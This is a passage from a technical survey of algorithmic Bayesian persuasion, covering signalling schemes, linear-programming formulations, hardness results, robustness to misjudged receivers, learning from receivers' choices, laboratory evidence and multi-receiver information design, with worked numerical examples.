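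A fast algorithm for the optimal payoff would therefore also compute Khintchine constants. The result is surprising because Border's theorem extends to auctions with different bidders. In persuasion, however, the receiver compares the recommended action with all the others, so the sender must also track the types of actions she does not recommend. When the actions are identical, x determines y, and Border's theorem is enough. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an algorithm could draw optimal recommendations without computing the optimal payoff.

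Good approximations are still possible in some of these problems. *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms* (Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper, 2025) studies a customer who can join one of K service locations or none. The locations' states are independent but may have different distributions. Each location solves a small linear program as if it were the only one, then sends its own signal. If the operator does not care which location the customer joins, this is the best possible scheme with separate signals. It gets at least a share 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of what a joint scheme would, which is the best possible guarantee. This share is 75 percent for two locations and never below 63 percent.

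The proof compares each location's results under the two schemes. A joint scheme cannot send more customers to a location than that location could attract alone, so separate signals lose customers only when several locations' signals are favorable at once. The same guarantee holds for an operator who prefers some locations to others, if the customer would not join any location without information.

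For instance, suppose in the buyer example that each product suits the buyer with probability 0.2, independently of the other. If only one product were offered, it would sell with probability 0.3. If the seller signals about the two products separately, the buyer takes product 2 whenever its signal is favorable, and product 1 when only that product's signal is favorable. She earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.81. Product 2 suits him with probability 0.2, and only product 1 suits him with probability 0.16, so with the best joint scheme she earns 1.5 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.16 × 1) = 0.84.

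The guarantee requires the locations' states to be independent. If they are correlated, Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues can guarantee only a share of 1/K, which is 10 percent for ten locations. They also construct an example showing that no guarantee for ten locations can exceed 26 percent.

Separate signals do worse when the receiver cares about a sum. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, give the example of a buyer considering a system whose parts come from different suppliers, each of which tests only its own part. The receiver acts if the expected sum of the parts' values reaches a cutoff. If a joint scheme gets him to act with probability q, separate signals can get him to act with probability at least q²/36, however many independent parts there are. The exponent in this guarantee cannot be lowered below 2.

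Suppose two parts are each worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the buyer adopts the system if its expected total value is at least 0. A joint scheme can send a single signal for the three states in which at least one part is good. Given that signal, the expected total is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so the buyer adopts with probability 3/4. With a separate signal for each part, the best scheme reveals nothing about one part, whose expected value stays at −1/2. The signal for the other part is "good" whenever that part is good and a fifth of the time when it is bad. The "good" signal has probability 3/5 and raises that part's expected value to 1/2, just enough for the buyer to adopt.

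A customer choosing among locations can ignore an unfavorable signal, but here every bad report lowers the sum. In this example, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 1/64. The theorem matters because the worst-case loss does not keep growing with the number of parts. If the input lists each part's possible values and their probabilities, a polynomial-time algorithm can find separate signals that meet the guarantee.

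### A prior known only through samples

Sometimes the sender has no formula for the prior, only a source of random draws from it, such as a database of past cases. The actions' payoffs may be correlated in any way, and there may be any number of states. Dughmi and Xu assume that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and give this procedure for a sender with n actions:

1. Observe the true state.
2. Draw K − 1 more states from the prior, and put the true state among them at a random position.
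3. Solve the obedience program as if these K states were equally likely, allowing the receiver to lose up to ε by obeying.
4. Draw a recommendation with the probabilities that the solution gives for the true state.

A sample of K = (256n²/ε⁴) log(4n/ε) states is enough to bring the sender's expected payoff within ε of the optimum. The receiver can gain at most ε by disobeying any recommendation.

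A scheme that is obedient on the sample is also obedient under the prior because, given the K sampled states, each is equally likely to be the true one. Showing that the sender's payoff is nearly optimal is harder. Her optimal scheme for the true prior might not be obedient on the sample, since the sample may contain too few of the states that lead to a rare recommendation. Dughmi and Xu therefore replace every recommendation with probability below ε/(4n) with the receiver's best action in the state that has occurred. He always wants to follow this advice, and the change lowers her payoff by at most ε/2. Standard bounds on sampling error cover the remaining recommendations.

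The running time is polynomial, but the guarantee requires very large samples. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 billion sampled states for each recommendation. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The sender cannot avoid either loss. To show that exact obedience can lower the sender's payoff, Dughmi and Xu use a city that wants a commuter to walk. Driving gives him a payoff of 1 in rain and 0 in sunshine, while walking gives him 1 − δ in rain and 1 in sunshine. If it always rains, an exactly obedient scheme can never recommend walking. But if it is sunny with probability 2δ/(1 + 2δ), always recommending walking is obedient and gives the city its best possible payoff. Telling the two climates apart takes on the order of 1/δ draws, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed sample size is always enough. If the commuter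 tolerates a loss of ε, and δ is at most ε, the city can recommend walking in either climate.

The second example shows why the sender cannot guarantee herself an exactly optimal payoff, even if the receiver tolerates small losses. There are three states, and the receiver gets 1 if his action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 for action 3 and 0 for the others. States 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1 − 2δ, δ and δ under one prior, and 1 − 2δ, 2δ and 0 under another. Under the first prior, the sender can reach her best payoff only by often recommending action 3 in state 2. Under the second, action 3 never matches the state, so a receiver who followed that recommendation would get at least 1/2 less in expectation than from his best alternative. When state 2 occurs, the sender therefore has to know whether state 3 is rare or impossible, and finding out again takes about 1/δ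 draws.

### Listing corners and actions

Even if the input lists the states, some methods are much slower than others. Mensch treats as open whether persuasion problems have polynomial-time solutions in general, because the number of outer points can grow very rapidly as states are added. The obedience program avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require listing the outer points.

Listing the corners works well when there are few states. With three states, each action region is a polygon with at most |A| + 2 sides, so 100 actions give at most 10,200 corners in total. Mensch notes that for any fixed number of states, known algorithms can list the outer points in polynomial time.

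If there are many more states than actions, the sender may be able to drop the states from the variables. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra do this when the receiver minimizes the squared distance between his action and the state, and the sender cares only about the action. Their only variables are the probabilities of the actions, so a problem with ten actions and 1,000 states has ten variables instead of 10,000.

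They also argue that most of the constraints become redundant when there are many states, so the worst-case computing time depends on the number of actions, not the number of states. This step does not hold in general. Suppose the actions are 1, 2 and 3, and the states are spread evenly between 0 and 3. If action 1 has probability z, with z at most 1/3, then action 3 can have probability at most about 1.5z(1 − z). This limit is a curve, and tracing it takes more linear constraints as the number of states grows. Their program still has far fewer variables than the obedience program, and their formula for worst-case computing time still gives a bound about |Ω| times lower.

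The number of actions can also be very large. A driver crossing a city has a huge number of possible routes, even if there are only a few traffic conditions. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, study receivers who choose paths or sets of items. They prove that approximating the sender's optimum within any constant factor can be NP-hard. When the allowed sets form a matroid, as when the receiver can choose any fixed number of items from a list, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of states.

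The optimal scheme can also be harder to compute when the receiver has private evidence about the state, because the sender has to plan for every way he might respond to it. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives an algorithm for a receiver with two actions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of states times the number of private signals. With ten states and three private signals, the exponential factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

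## What happens when the receiver's payoffs are misjudged or unknown?

So far we have assumed that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs and prior, and knows that he updates by Bayes' rule. Her best scheme depends heavily on this knowledge, because it usually brings the receiver to beliefs on the borders of his action regions, where he is indifferent. If she is even slightly wrong about him, he can choose a different action from the one she intended.

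### A small error at the border

In the buyer example, suppose an unsuitable product gives the buyer a payoff of −7/3 instead of −2. His expected payoff from product i is then pᵢ − (7/3)(1 − pᵢ), which is at least zero when pᵢ ≥ 0.7. The seller's old scheme raises his belief that a product is suitable only to 2/3 when it recommends that product, so he never buys, and she earns 0 instead of 0.9.

A seller who knew the true cost would recommend each product with probability 1/7 in state 0, down from 1/6. Each product suits the buyer with probability 0.2, so she could now sell each with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, and earn 0.286 × 1 + 0.286 × 2 = 0.857. This cautious scheme earns the same amount if the cost turns out to be 2. Overestimating the cost therefore loses her only 0.043, while underestimating it loses her all her earnings. She should choose the cautious scheme if she thinks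 the higher cost has a probability above 1/21.

Errors about other parts of the model do the same damage. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give the example of a seller whose apples are good with probability 1/3. The buyer gets 1 from a good apple and −1 from a bad one. The seller calls every good apple "probably good", along with 49.9 percent of the bad ones, so the buyer is just willing to buy. He would refuse if any of these were true:

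- He believes that 32 percent of the apples are good, not a third.
- A good apple is worth 0.98 to him, not 1.
- The seller's randomizing device calls 50.1 percent of the bad apples "probably good".

To be safe against the first error, the seller would have to call only 47 percent of the bad apples "probably good." Her sales would fall from about 66.6 to 64.7 percent of the apples.

The receiver may also update incorrectly. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a receiver who underreacts to evidence, moving only a fraction λ of the way from his prior to the Bayesian posterior. If λ is 0.9, a signal that would give a Bayesian buyer a belief of 2/3 in product 2 gives this buyer a belief of only 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62, so he refuses. The seller has to aim for a Bayesian posterior of about 0.72, which lowers her best payoff to 0.835. If λ is below 7/12, he does not buy even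 when she proves that a product suits him.

### Moving beliefs inside their regions

The general remedy is to move each posterior slightly inside its action region, so that the receiver prefers the recommended action by some margin. If a scheme induces the beliefs μ_s, the sender can pick a belief c_s in the interior of each recommended action's region and replace μ_s with (1 − ε)μ_s + εc_s, where ε is small. The new belief is also inside the region because regions are convex.

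The new beliefs may no longer average to the prior, but the sender can correct this by occasionally disclosing the state. Doing so with a total probability of at most ε/p, where p is the smallest prior probability of any state, is always enough. Her loss is therefore proportional to ε, and larger when some state is rare. The margin protects her only against errors smaller than itself, as the apple seller's 0.1 percentage points show.

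This remedy works only when the belief regions have an interior. The seller earned 1.2 instead of 0.9 when she could also offer a rental that was a best choice only at the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If an unsuitable rental costs the buyer 1.01 in state 0 instead of 1, the rental is never a best choice, and no adjustment of the scheme can recover the extra 0.3. A seller who is at all unsure about this cost should plan without the rental.

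### Receivers who settle for nearly the best action

Yang and Zhang assume that the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best one, and that he takes whichever of these is worst for the sender. This lets them account for errors without listing the possible ones. The sender chooses the scheme that gives her the highest payoff under this assumption. The assumption reverses the usual rule that ties are broken in the sender's favor, and it also covers near-ties.

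With δ = 0.1 in the buyer example, the seller can count on selling product 2 only if buying nothing is at least 0.1 worse for the buyer. This requires 3p₂ − 2 ≥ 0.1, or p₂ ≥ 0.7. The same threshold applies to product 1. The cautious scheme above is therefore also her best scheme against this buyer, and it guarantees her 0.857.

Here the sender still only recommends actions, but the recommendation principle does not hold in general. Yang and Zhang show this with an example that has three states and two actions. States 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the third state is very rare. Both players get 1 if the action matches state 0 or state 1 and 0 otherwise, and δ is 1. If the receiver is certain of state 0 or state 1, the wrong action is exactly 1 worse than the right one, so he doesn't take it. If he has any doubt, the gap is smaller than 1 and he may take either action.

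The sender therefore needs a separate signal for each state, including the rare one, to earn almost 1. With only two recommendations, she must attach the rare state to at least one of them. That recommendation then fails, however small the probability, and she earns about 1/2.

The remedy is to let a signal specify a pair (A, ã), where A is the set of acceptable actions and ã is the best one. Merging two signals with the same pair preserves that pair, because the inequalities that define A and ã are linear in the belief. Merging also cannot lower the sender's guarantee, which is her lowest payoff from the actions in A, because one worst action for the merged signal does no more harm than a separate worst action for each original signal. With n actions, there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ possible pairs, or 12 for three actions and 5,120 for ten.

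The problem is again a linear program. Write x(A, ã, ω) for the joint mass of a signal and a state, and g(A, ã) for the payoff that the signal guarantees the sender, weighted by its probability. She maximizes Σ g(A, ã), summed over all pairs, subject to

- g(A, ã) ≤ Σ x(A, ã, ω) v(a, ω) for each action a in A,
- Σ x(A, ã, ω) [u(ã, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for each action b,
- Σ x(A, ã, ω) [u(ã, ω) − u(b, ω) − δ] ≥ 0 for each action b outside A,

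where these sums run over the states, and the masses are nonnegative and add up to the prior in each state. (Yang and Zhang print the third inequality with its sign reversed in one version of the program.) No constraint requires the actions in A to be acceptable. Including an unnecessary action in A can only lower the guarantee, so the sender has no reason to do it.

The program is reasonably small when there are few actions. When there are few states, most pairs never arise at any belief. The possible comparisons among n actions give at most 2n² hyperplanes, and in a space of few dimensions these cut the simplex into a number of cells that grows only polynomially with n. To find the pairs that arise, the algorithm starts with the pair at the prior. It then repeatedly adds an action to A, removes one, or changes ã, and tests each new pair with a small linear program. Yang and Zhang prove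 that this search reaches every pair that arises, so the computation takes polynomial time for any fixed number of states.

With many states and many actions, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. The proof starts from a puzzle that is itself NP-hard: given N integers that add up to zero, decide whether exactly half of them also add up to zero. Each integer becomes an equally likely state, and three kinds of actions threaten the sender:

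1. If a signal gives some state a probability above 2/N, an action that pays the sender 0 becomes acceptable.
2. If a signal gives some state a positive probability below 2/N, an action that pays her less than 1/2 becomes acceptable.
3. If the integers of the remaining states do not add up to zero, the receiver's best action pays her less than 1/2.

The sender can therefore earn 1/2 only with signals that leave exactly N/2 equally likely states whose integers sum to zero. Such signals exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

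Yang and Zhang also give an algorithm that comes within ε of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows with the logarithm of the input size. It groups beliefs by the sender's approximate payoffs but never rounds the receiver's payoffs, since a tiny error in them could change his response. The guarantee is only of theoretical interest because, for ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of signals is about 10³⁷⁴⁷, whereas the exact program needs 5,120.

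### Learning the regions from the receiver's choices

A sender who faces the same kind of receiver repeatedly can learn from his choices. Bacchiocchi and colleagues assume that she knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. In each round she announces a scheme, sees the state, sends a signal and sees the receiver's action. They measure her performance by regret, the total payoff she loses over T rounds compared with using the best scheme in every round.

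Since she cannot compute posteriors without the prior, she describes each signal by its slice, the list of its probabilities in the different states. In the buyer example, a buyer who sees a signal with slice (x₀, x₁, x₂) prefers product 2 to nothing when

0.2x₂ − 1.2x₀ − 0.4x₁ ≥ 0.

Each coefficient is a prior probability times a payoff difference, such as 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. If the seller estimated the two factors separately, she would get the border slightly wrong, and even a slight error could make her miss one of the receiver's best responses. So she uses a three-phase algorithm to learn the border directly, up to a common scale.

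The seller estimates the prior by counting how often each state occurs. She then rules out slices whose signals would almost never come up under that estimate, because testing them would take too many rounds.

To test a slice, the seller announces a scheme that contains it, waits until its signal comes up and observes the buyer's action. She can find a border by testing slices along a line and repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. On the line (1 − t, 0, t), the buyer refuses product 2 at t = 1/2 and t = 3/4 but buys it at t = 7/8, so the border lies between 3/4 and 7/8. Its exact position is t = 6/7. If the seller knows that this value is a fraction with a denominator of at most 50, she can identify it exactly after 12 tests, because two such fractions differ by at least 1/2,450 and the remaining interval is 1/4,096 wide. This point and a second one, such as (0, 1/3, 2/3), determine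 the whole border. With d states, she needs d − 1 independent points for each border.

The seller then solves the linear program over the corners of the regions she has found. Her estimate of the prior affects only how often she expects to send each signal, so an error in it makes her choice of scheme slightly worse but doesn't change how the receiver responds to a signal.

The regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the total loss grows about tenfold, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate. The loss can also grow exponentially with the number of states or actions, and this is unavoidable in the worst case. The hard cases are those in which the sender has to find an action that is best at only one belief.

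### Receivers who know something else

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* considers a sender who knows the prior and both players' payoffs but not what else the receiver learns. The receiver combines the sender's signal with a private one and chooses between two actions. The paper's example is an online platform whose customers also read reviews on another site.

Take a single product with the usual payoffs of 1 and −2, so that the buyer needs odds of at least 2 to 1 that it suits him. Suppose the review is favorable for 80 percent of suitable products and 40 percent of unsuitable ones. A favorable review doubles his odds, and an unfavorable one cuts them to a third. If p is the belief that the seller's signal alone would give him, his behavior is as follows:

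| Belief from the seller's signal | When he buys | Purchase rate if suitable | Purchase rate if unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 1/2 | never | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 ≤ p < 6/7 | after a favorable review | 80% | 40% |
| p ≥ 6/7 | always | 100% | 100% |

The seller never sees a review, but she can learn everything she needs from the purchase rates. The rates jump where a kind of review changes the buyer's choice, and the height of each jump shows how likely that kind of review is in each state.

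With more states, each private signal divides the belief simplex with its own hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes can create very many cells. To avoid exploring them one by one, the algorithm draws a random line from beliefs where the receiver prefers one action to beliefs where he prefers the other. Along this line, the frequency of each action only rises or only falls, with at most one jump per private signal, so the sender can find the jumps by binary search. She then commits to a scheme with a safety margin.

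The sender's regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this is about 31,600 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 if it grew like √T. She has to estimate purchase rates in each state, which takes many rounds at beliefs that make a state very unlikely. The guarantee requires that no cell is too thin, that she knows a lower bound on the cells' width, and that the receiver is never indifferent when he knows the state.

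In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) study the opposite case, in which the sender knows the true distribution of states and the payoffs but not the receiver's prior, which may be wrong. One of their examples is a platform that charges for access to a language model. The platform always wants the user to continue, but the user wants to pay only for answers that solve his problem.

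The apple seller can learn her buyer's prior by changing how often she calls a bad apple "probably good". If she says this about a share b of the bad apples, he buys when his prior is at least b/(1 + b). Suppose his prior lies between 0.30 and 0.36. Setting b = 0.4925 shows whether it is above or below 0.33, which halves the range. Each further trial can halve it again, so ten trials narrow it to about 0.00006.

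A buyer who expects to return might refuse a good offer to appear more pessimistic and get better information later. To prevent this, Li and Lin have the seller record his first response to the relevant signal, ignore what he does for a fixed number of rounds, and only then adjust the scheme. The buyer cares less about later payoffs, so a long enough delay makes any substantial deception unprofitable. He may still misreport when he is close to indifferent, but the resulting error is small. Li and Lin also prove a lower bound on regret to show that his impatience is necessary.

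After the search, the seller adds a safety margin to her scheme, because a scheme that is optimal for one prior can fail badly under a very close prior. Her regret is then at most proportional to (log T)², which grows more slowly than √T because she asks targeted questions instead of estimating frequencies from random samples.

Li and Lin prove the same rate for a more demanding benchmark, the best a sender who knew the prior could do by planning all T rounds together. Such a sender can reward obedience in one round with useful information in later rounds. In this setting, an ordinary safety margin makes the current recommendation more attractive but may lower what the receiver expects to gain from future ones, and he may then stop participating. Li and Lin therefore adjust each round's scheme without lowering his expected payoff from obeying.

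### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

Laboratory subjects respond to information in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than Bayesian receivers would. Fréchette and colleagues ran 24 sessions with 384 students at New York University. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for correctly guessing the color of the drawn ball, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Senders used sliders to set the probability of each message for each color. Each subject played 25 paid rounds in a fixed role with changing partners, and the analysis used the last ten.

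In theory the best scheme always sends "red" for a red ball and sends it half the time for a blue one, so a receiver who sees "red" thinks the probability that the ball is red is exactly 1/2. The experimenters varied how likely the sender was to be bound by the announced scheme (20, 80 or 100 percent). In some sessions senders could misreport the color, while in others they could only withhold it. The table shows the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make, so it measures only the senders' behavior.

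| Commitment | Can misreport: theory | Can misreport: observed | Can only withhold: theory | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could misreport and less informative when they could not. With full commitment, the two rules should have led to the same result, but they did not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power, always sending "red" if they could misreport and revealing everything if they could not. With 80 percent commitment, about 30 percent of strategies under each rule fit this description.

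In an early presentation by Fréchette and colleagues, fully committed senders who could misreport sent "red" for 74 percent of red balls and 44 percent of blue ones on average. After seeing "red", a Bayesian receiver who faced this average scheme would believe the ball was red with probability only 0.46 and would guess blue.

Receivers understood that they could rely little on an announced scheme unless the sender was committed to it. When a "red" message would raise a trusting receiver's belief from below 1/2 to above it, red guesses rose by about 40 percentage points under full commitment, but only by about 6 when the sender was bound to the scheme 20 percent of the time.

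Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, looked at receivers more closely in a simpler version with 70 subjects, two messages and full commitment. A Bayesian receiver guesses red whenever the posterior is at least 1/2. The subjects guessed red 57 percent of the time when it was above 1/2 and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They also reacted to the message's label, which should not matter given the posterior. At posteriors of at least 1/2, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after "red" but only 38 percent after "blue".

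Most receivers were nonetheless systematic. For 46 percent of them, every guess fit some personal threshold, and for 89 percent, more than four fifths of the guesses did. The thresholds varied widely, and only a quarter were within 5 percentage points of the threshold that a Bayesian receiver's guesses would have given. Some receivers wanted more evidence than they needed, and others accepted too little.

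Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a sender facing such varied receivers should aim for a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. If the sender always sends "red" for a red ball, this means also sending it for about 37 percent of blue balls, which raises the receiver's belief that the ball is red to about 0.57 after that message. The experimental results thus support the same safety margin as the theory of uncertain payoffs. The best partial disclosure still earns senders more than full disclosure, which earns more than no disclosure.

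In another type of session, with 72 subjects, the experimenters lowered the prize for a correct red guess to 67 cents, which raised the receiver's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4. Theory predicts that senders then reveal much more, so that the gap between the average posteriors for red and blue balls, a measure of informativeness, rises from 0.25 to 0.63. The observed gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

Evidence from simpler designs is more favorable to the receivers. In Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017), senders in pilot sessions picked one of six ready-made schemes. Receivers behaved as predicted, but senders did not settle on the scheme that paid them best. Fréchette and colleagues report that in Nguyen's full study a large share of senders chose well, given how receivers responded. Receivers also seem more likely to obey when they understand the scheme. In an online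 matching experiment by Fiala, subjects followed recommendations less often when their own interests conflicted with the group's, and those who misunderstood the policy accounted for much of the difference.

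## What changes with several receivers?

Suppose the seller faces two buyers, each with the payoffs and prior of the buyer example, and earns 1 if at least one of them buys something. If both buyers see the same signal, they hold the same belief, so she can make a sale with probability at most 0.6, as under her earlier scheme.

She does better by writing to each buyer privately. In states 1 and 2 she recommends the suitable product to both. State 0 has probability 0.6, and she uses 0.2 of it to recommend a product to the first buyer only and another 0.2 to recommend one to the second buyer only. In every state, each buyer gets each recommendation with the same probability as before, so he still obeys. At least one of them buys with probability 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. With a third buyer, she would always make at least one sale.

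### Obedience when others act too

The linear program extends to any finite number of receivers, even if they care about each other's actions. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for each receiver, and a₋ᵢ lists the actions of everyone except receiver i. The sender chooses the joint masses x(a, ω) of profiles and states, and tells each receiver only his own action. The constraints are:

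- Σ x(a, ω) = μ₀(ω) for each state ω, summed over all profiles,
- Σ x(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0 for each receiver i and each pair of his actions aᵢ and b, summed over the states and the others' actions,
- x(a, ω) ≥ 0 for each profile and state.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, call a joint distribution of this kind a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that signaling schemes can produce in equilibrium, where each receiver's action is best for him given his signal and the others' behavior. The merging argument still works because, from receiver i's point of view, the others' actions are part of the unknown state. With one receiver, a₋ᵢ disappears and the constraints reduce to those of the earlier program. With one state, the constraints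 define correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974.

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) uses an example with two firms to show when private signals help. A government wants as much investment as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and investing pays a firm 0.5 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, plus ε if the other firm invests too. The best scheme makes both firms invest whenever the state is good. The table gives the highest probability with which the government can get each firm to invest in the bad state.

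| Extra payoff ε if both invest | Same signal to both firms | Signals that make both invest as rarely as possible in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| −0.1 | 0.364 | 0.400 |

If the firms benefit from each other's investment, a shared signal makes investing more attractive, because each firm knows that the other will follow. If they are rivals, the government should tell only one of them to invest in the bad state. (For rivals, the article assumes a gain above 0.5 in the good state, which can make one of its probabilities negative. The calculation works at 0.5.)

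Receivers who already know something are harder to persuade. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016), a regulator wants to stop a depositor from running on a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying pays the depositor 0.9 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is not, and running pays 0. The regulator can reduce the probability of a run on an insolvent bank to 10 percent. If the depositor has his own signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, the minimum rises to 43 percent, even if the regulator knows the signal. With many players, more prior information, as ranked by a suitable extension of Blackwell's order, also shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every game.

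### Beliefs that cannot occur together

With private signals, the sender cannot induce every joint distribution of posteriors in which each receiver's posteriors average to the prior. Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, each with prior probability 1/2, and let x₁ and x₂ be two receivers' posterior probabilities for state 1. If (x₁, x₂) is (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half, each receiver's posteriors average to 1/2, so either receiver's distribution is possible on its own. The joint distribution is impossible because the receivers would always be certain of opposite states, so one of them would be certain of a false state, which Bayesian updating rules out.

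Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, study which joint distributions of beliefs can occur when there are two states. If a distribution has finitely many belief pairs, a linear program can check whether it can occur. The variables are the amounts of each pair's probability that belong to state 1. For each belief of each receiver, the amounts at the pairs containing that belief must add up to the belief times its total probability. In the example, the pair (0, 1) has probability 1/2. The first receiver's belief requires the amount there to be 0 and the second's requires it to be 1/2, so the program has no solution.

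For two receivers there is also a direct test, which Arieli and colleagues credit to a 1995 article by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. For any sets of beliefs A₁ and A₂,

P(x₁ ∈ A₁ and x₂ ∉ A₂) ≥ P(state 1 and x₁ ∈ A₁) − P(state 1 and x₂ ∈ A₂),

and the same must hold with the receivers swapped. We can compute the right-hand side from the beliefs alone, since each probability is a sum of beliefs times their frequencies. The inequality is necessary because the first event on the right can exceed the second only by cases in which it occurs without the second. It is harder to prove that the inequalities are sufficient.

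Receivers' beliefs can differ often and still pass the test. Suppose each of two receivers has belief r or 1 − r, each with probability 1/2, where r is above 1/2, and their beliefs agree with probability c. Taking A₁ = {r} and A₂ = {1 − r} gives c/2 ≥ r/2 − (1 − r)/2, or c ≥ 2r − 1. The receivers can therefore disagree up to two thirds of the time when r is 2/3, but must always agree when r is 1.

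With three or more receivers, testing every pair is not enough. Arieli and colleagues prove a general condition by imagining a mediator who trades a good worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The mediator trades with each receiver at a price equal to that receiver's belief, so each receiver breaks even on average, and so does the mediator. A joint distribution of beliefs is possible if and only if no such trading plan would guarantee the mediator an expected profit.

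For example, two receivers' beliefs can be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but three receivers' beliefs cannot. If they were, the mediator could sell one unit to each receiver whose belief is above 2/3 and buy one from each whose belief is below 1/3. On average, she would collect 2/3 more than she pays the receivers. The units she supplies from her own stock would cost her at most 5/9 on average, so her average profit would be at least 1/9.

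### Why the limit on signals disappears

With one receiver and two states, some optimal scheme induces at most two beliefs. With two receivers, this limit fails. Take a sender who earns |x₁ − x₂|³, so she wants the receivers to disagree as much as possible. Fully informing one receiver and telling the other nothing earns her 1/8. She earns 4/27, or about 0.148, from this distribution:

- (0, 2/3) with probability 1/4
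- (2/3, 0) with probability 1/4
- (2/3, 2/3) with probability 1/2

In state 0, exactly one receiver learns the state. In state 1, neither does, although they could work it out by comparing beliefs.

This distribution is extreme, meaning it is not a mixture of other possible ones. Some extreme distribution is always optimal, so a limit on the number of belief profiles in extreme distributions would also limit the number of signals a sender needs. Arieli and colleagues prove that there is no such limit by constructing, for every prior and any number of receivers from two up, an extreme distribution with infinitely many belief profiles. If the receivers have finitely many actions, the sender still needs only one recommendation per action for each receiver.

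These results assume that each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and his own action. If his payoff also depends on the others' actions, he has to form beliefs about their beliefs, and the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ no longer determines everyone's behavior. The obedience program covers this case and can be written without any beliefs in it.

### One signal for everyone

If all the signals are public, the receivers share one posterior, so we can still work in the belief simplex. The region for each action profile is the intersection of the receivers' own action regions, so it is a polytope. The sender's best payoff is still the concave closure of her value function, evaluated at the prior.

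*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely states, A, B and C, which are a candidate's possible positions on an issue. Each voter prefers a different position. A voter's payoff from electing the candidate is 1 if she holds his preferred position and −1 if not, and his payoff from electing her rival is always −1/4. He therefore votes for her if his preferred position has probability at least 3/8. She wins no votes if the sender discloses nothing and one vote under full disclosure. The sender can win her two votes by announcing one position she does not hold, chosen at random with equal probability from the two. The other two positions then have probability 1/2 each, so she always wins a majority.

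The sender in the voting example can also do worse with public signals than with private ones. If the candidate needed all three votes, she could never win with a public signal, because each voter would have to give his preferred position a probability of at least 3/8, and the three probabilities would add up to more than 1. With private signals, the sender could always recommend her to the voter who likes her true position and, with probability 5/6, to both of the others as well. A voter who hears the recommendation then gives his preferred position probability exactly 3/8, so she wins unanimously 5/6 of the time.

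The linear program for public signals has a joint mass for each profile and state, and it requires every receiver to obey after each profile. With thirty voters and two candidates, there are more than a billion profiles. If there are few states, most profiles never arise at any belief. Castiglioni and colleagues cite a proof that, with many states and exact obedience, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. This holds even if each receiver has two actions and the sender's payoff adds up over receivers.

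Computer scientists have therefore weakened obedience by letting each receiver lose up to ε, as in Dughmi and Xu's sampling procedure, and they call the resulting schemes ε-persuasive. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that this does not allow a polynomial-time algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles, is true. For a small constant ε, finding an ε-persuasive scheme that earns any fixed share of the optimum then takes at least quasi-polynomial time, even when the receivers are voters choosing between two candidates.

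They also give an algorithm that reaches this speed. It considers only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k grows with the logarithm of the input size, and solves a linear program over them. Any posterior is an average of such beliefs, and replacing it with them lowers the sender's payoff only slightly if the receivers tolerate small losses. Receivers who do not tolerate small losses may refuse, as the buyer did when the seller slightly misjudged his payoffs.

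### Signals that leak upward

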